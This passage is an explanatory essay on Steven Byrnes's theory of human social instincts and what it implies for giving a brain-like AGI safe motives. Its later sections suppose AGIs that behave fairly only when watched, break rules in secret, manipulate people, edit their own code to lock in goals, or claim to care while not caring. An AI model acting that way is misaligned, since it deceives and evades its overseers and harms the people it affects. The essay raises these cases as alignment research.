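Baby geese may do this when they become attached to their mothers. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a nearby object, normally its mother, and then follows it around. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how this could work. A simple innate circuit in the midbrain detects anything vaguely mother-like and sends a training signal to another group of neurons, which learn to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. After the critical hours the training stops, and the gosling follows whatever those neurons have learned to recognise. Genes specify the crude detector, the training period and where the learning neurons send their output, but not what the mother looks like, which would explain why goslings sometimes follow boots or boxes.

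In a comment on Turner's essay, Cannell calls the general version of this idea proxy matching. The proxy is an innate circuit that only roughly detects what an animal needs to care about. During some early phase, the proxy is active at about the same times as one of the concepts the cortex is learning. That correlation lets the brain attach the right reaction to the concept, which gradually takes over from the proxy.

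Kinship is one of Cannell's examples of proxy matching. No sense organ detects shared genes, but the brain could estimate kinship from the amount of cortex it devotes to modelling a person. That amount increases with familiarity, and the most familiar people are usually relatives. Similarly, people seldom feel attracted to those they grew up with, but this protection against incest fails for siblings who grew up apart. Such mistakes are the best evidence for proxy matching, because a circuit that detected actual kinship wouldn't make them.

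Turner wasn't persuaded, because imprinting depends on things an animal can see, which genes could always specify. It is much harder to think of a crude signal for "this person is cheating me" that is reliable enough to explain why people are so keen to punish cheats. Cannell thinks anger and the sense of justice belong to a single innate mechanism for punishment, and notes that people even get angry at objects. But Cannell doesn't say what the signal for cheating would be.

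### From a newborn's gaze to a bad conscience

Byrnes gives a much more detailed account of social motives in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which he last revised as a preprint in May 2026. It relies on what he calls short-term predictors. These are small groups of neurons, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, that learn to predict the brainstem's reactions. For example, a brainstem circuit makes a man jumpy when a spider scuttles past. A predictor learns which of his thoughts go with that reaction, and eventually the mere thought of a spider makes him jumpy. In its simplest form, the learning rule could be:

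change in a connection = η × (actual reaction − predicted reaction) × activity of the input

Here η is the learning rate. Genes can set it and build the circuit that produces the actual reaction without specifying which neurons will represent spiders. The brainstem also directs the man's attention to the spider, so he doesn't learn to feel jumpy about whatever he was daydreaming about.

The predictor's output also has to affect reward. *Social drives 1* (2025) explains that if the man felt bad only while he could see a spider, he would learn to shut his eyes. Because believing that a spider is nearby also feels bad, he has a reason to deal with the spider even when he can't see it.

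Now suppose a girl grows up to feel bad about lying to her father, even when he will never find out. Byrnes's account would explain it like this:

| Step | What happens | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Noticing people | As a newborn, she looks towards face-like patterns. A signal in her hypothalamus or brainstem registers that a person is there. | Experiments show the preference for faces. Nobody has located the signal. |
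| 2. Thinking of people | Predictors learn what goes with that signal, so the thought of her father now triggers it too. | Byrnes is confident, but this assumes that the cortex learns from scratch. |
| 3. Knowing her own feelings | Another predictor learns to link her concept of feeling pleased with actually being pleased. It learns only while she is attending to her own body. | Conjecture |
| 4. Reading his feelings | When she notices her father, her attention to her own body lapses for a fraction of a second. If "pleased" comes to mind then, it is about him, and her brainstem receives a signal that he is pleased. | Conjecture |
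| 5. Sharing his feelings | Another circuit treats him as a friend and turns his pleasure into reward for her. | More speculative, since nobody has found the neurons |
| 6. Wanting approval | The circuit responds most strongly when he looks at her or speaks to her. He is usually thinking about her then, so she comes to want him to be pleased with her. | Follows only if steps 4 and 5 are right |
| 7. Having a conscience | Imagining his disappointment sets off the same circuit, so a secret lie feels bad. | Conjecture, though it fits everyday experience |

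No step requires genes to identify the neurons for "father", "lie" or "honesty". The circuit in step 5 follows a rule that is roughly:

reward = importance × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

Importance is how much seems to be at stake for her in dealing with that person. Friendship is negative for an enemy, and apparent pleasure is negative when the person seems unhappy. A friend's suffering is therefore punishing, while an enemy's is rewarding because two negatives make a positive. Byrnes divides the results into four kinds of reward:

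| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want your friend to be happy | Approval: you want your friend to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you enjoy your enemy's suffering | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Some experiments fit parts of this account. Rats will free a trapped rat, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes admits that rats may have a simpler mechanism, such as finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which researchers linked one person's joy to rewards for the participants, who came to care more about that person and still did after the rewards stopped. This suggests that people can learn to care through reward, but adults already have whatever social instincts humans are born with, so the experiment is weak evidence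 about how babies begin to care.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks empathy needs no special wiring, because a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will naturally apply the same predictions to other people. If so, a brain-like AGI would develop empathy without anyone building it in. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. A child may flinch the first time she sees someone else take a punch, but if her predictors kept learning, they would soon register that it didn't hurt her. To prevent this, the predictor in step 3 learns only while she attends to her own body. Byrnes's objection is a good reason not to rely on empathy appearing by itself, but it doesn't show that the brain solves the problem in his way.

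Approval also doesn't easily explain why people punish others for breaking harmless rules. A commenter on *Social drives 2* pointed out that punishing someone wins approval only if people already take punishment as a sign of what the punisher values. Byrnes then proposed that people first get angry when others make their lives worse, and onlookers learn to read anger as a sign of what someone cares about. Only then can people win approval by getting angry when someone breaks a rule.

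### Whether heritable values refute this

Turner and Quintin Pope built shard theory on the idea that people learn most of their values. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* that people's values are substantially heritable, which he thinks a theory with so little innate content can't explain.

Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, then

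heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose scores on a questionnaire about religious belief correlated at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. The estimated heritability, or share of the variation in scores due to genetic differences, would be 40%.

Such a figure doesn't show how genes make the difference. Byrnes accepts the heritability research and cites it as his main reason for attributing personality differences to the strength of innate drives rather than to upbringing. Suppose a woman barely reacts to people in the background but reacts strongly when someone looks her in the eye. Her social circuit will mostly be active when other people are thinking about her, so she will learn to care a lot about their approval and less about their welfare. A genetic difference in how readily she reacts to faces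 could therefore affect her choice of career, her politics and how much she gives to charity, although no gene refers to any of these.

Genes can also affect values through learning rates and other settings. Animals learn to avoid a food more readily if nausea comes minutes or hours after eating than if it comes immediately, so their learning rule seems to be innately tuned to a delay. Two people with the same rewards but different settings could learn different things from the same childhood.

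A reply to Miller's essay suggests that the brain's innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, but even a few thousand lines would allow the circuitry to vary a lot between people.

Heritability is also a poor measure of how much is innate, because it concerns only differences between people. If everyone had the same inborn love for their children, its heritability would be zero. Miller's objection is convincing against the view that genes give everyone the same few rewards and experience explains all the differences. To refute Turner's view, Miller would have to show that genes affect some specific value in a way that rewards and learning settings can't explain.

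### Same cortex, different motives

In *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (2025), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Byrnes describes the reward function of a brain-like AGI as a slot in its source code that programmers can fill as they like. Suppose a company fills that slot with its bank balance and otherwise copies the human cortex perfectly. Its AGI would learn English and what people consider fair, because both would help it keep customers, but it would have no reason to be fair when nobody could find out.

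A built-in drive to attend to speech, like the one Reynolds proposes for infants, wouldn't change this. It might help the AGI learn a language quickly and get to know people very well, but both would be just as useful for manipulating people as for helping them.

Rewarding good behaviour from outside is not enough either. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes imagines an owner who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to want the owner to notice it following the rules, so it might still break them in secret. The girl's reward depends partly on her own thoughts, so lying feels bad when she imagines what her father would think, whether or not he knows. Byrnes says that a brain-like AGI will lack this approval reward unless programmers write it in, and that nobody yet knows how.

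Language models, which learn largely by imitating people, behave to some extent as if they had approval reward. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become AGI. Their continued progress makes this forecast more likely to be wrong, but his argument about brain-like systems doesn't depend on the forecast.

A loving human family brings out kindness in a child partly because the child has instincts that respond to that love. Many people suggest raising an AGI in such a family, but Byrnes points out in *Two paths forward* that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. In a 2017 paper, Jilk and colleagues more sensibly proposed first giving the AGI human social instincts and then raising it in a family.

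Even then, the effects of upbringing might not last. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its upbringing ended, as adults do when they move to a distant city and drop habits their parents taught them. Over time, its behaviour would depend more on its rewards and on the world it encountered. Byrnes still thinks upbringing deserves attention, because an AGI might do something irreversible before those effects faded, or edit its own code to make its early goals permanent.

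### Designed rewards or copied instincts

Byrnes sees two main ways to give a brain-like AGI acceptable motives. In the first, which he calls controlled AGI, designers would choose a goal, such as inventing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and use rewards and other tools to make the AGI want it. In the second, social-instinct AGI, designers would copy the innate drives behind human compassion and moral feeling, probably with changes, and let the AGI develop its own goals. They would trust it because they understood where its goals came from, even if they didn't know exactly what the goals were.

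The access problem makes the controlled route difficult. A programmer can't write a reward for "a better solar cell" by pointing to the neurons that represent one, because the AGI hasn't yet learned the concept. A simpler reward that seems to match the goal can lead to something quite different. The programmer could wait until the AGI has learned the concept, then find it and attach a reward to it, but the concept may change as the AGI keeps learning.

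The advantage of copying human instincts is that we can already see what they do in humans. *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes human social instincts as an apparent proof that some reward functions don't lead to ruthless pursuit of power. But that proof comes from people, who have human bodies and grow up among other humans. An AGI would have a different childhood and might have ten times as many simulated neurons as any person has real ones. Byrnes also expects researchers to understand the instincts only partly, perhaps the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for most of the behaviour. Designers therefore couldn't assume that the AGI would turn out like a decent person. They would need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral motives, and nobody has one yet.

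Designers might also want to leave some instincts out. In Byrnes's model, preventing the friendship setting from going below zero would remove schadenfreude. He thinks such edits are possible but expects side effects. For example, if he is right that people learn to enforce rules by first treating rule-breakers as enemies, the edited AGI might never stand up for a rule.

Sympathy by itself could be dangerous too. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and a person can end that feeling by helping, looking away or deciding that the friend deserves it. *Social drives 1* adds that sympathy gives people some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents this, because people care what the other person would think. An AGI with sympathy but no desire for approval might therefore try to make people happy against their will.

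Byrnes recommends working on both routes, since designers could combine them. For example, they could add social instincts to a controlled AGI in case its goals turn out to be wrong. He doesn't claim that approval reward would make an AGI safe. Competition could also undermine either route, because companies might make more money with AGIs that are more selfish or less closely supervised.

### What each view of language would change

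The three positions on language suggest different ways to put values into an AGI and to check that they are there.

| What a child needs to learn grammar | How designers could specify values | How they could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in grammar | Possibly attach rewards to some built-in concepts, and choose other rewards | Inspect those concepts, then test whether learning has changed how the system uses them |
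| A general learner with modest innate biases | Choose rewards, what the system attends to and when it learns | Examine its early development as well as its code |
| A cortex that learns from scratch | Choose rewards and crude detectors that train learned values | Find the learned concepts in the trained system, and check again as it goes on learning |

The nativist position could make the task easiest, because it would challenge Turner's argument. If the cortex had an innate category for the main-clause "is" that children move to form a question, genes would have specified something abstract that no sense organ can detect. They might then have specified "person" or "promise" too, and engineers might be able to build such concepts into an AGI at known places in its network. But if Universal Grammar is only a set of constraints on development, it could shape grammar without fixing which neurons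 represent a main clause, and the access problem would remain unsolved.

Built-in concepts wouldn't provide motives, any more than an innate moral grammar would, so designers would still have to choose the AGI's rewards.

On the middle view, early experience matters more, because attention and timing influence what a system learns first. A gosling that imprinted on a boot during the critical hours has the same kind of innate machinery as one that imprinted on its mother, but it wants to follow the boot. Someone who inspected only an AGI's reward code could miss such a difference, so designers would need to record what the AGI attended to during training and when each part of it stopped learning.

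If the cortex learns from scratch, designers can't read an AGI's values from its starting state, because it doesn't have any yet. They would have to find out what "fair" means inside the trained system and whether that concept affects its choices. Byrnes doubts that examining the network and testing the AGI in isolation would be enough without a good theory of how its rewards shape its motives. On any of the three views, asking the AGI would settle little, because an AGI that had learned human language and norms could say it cared about people whether or not it did.
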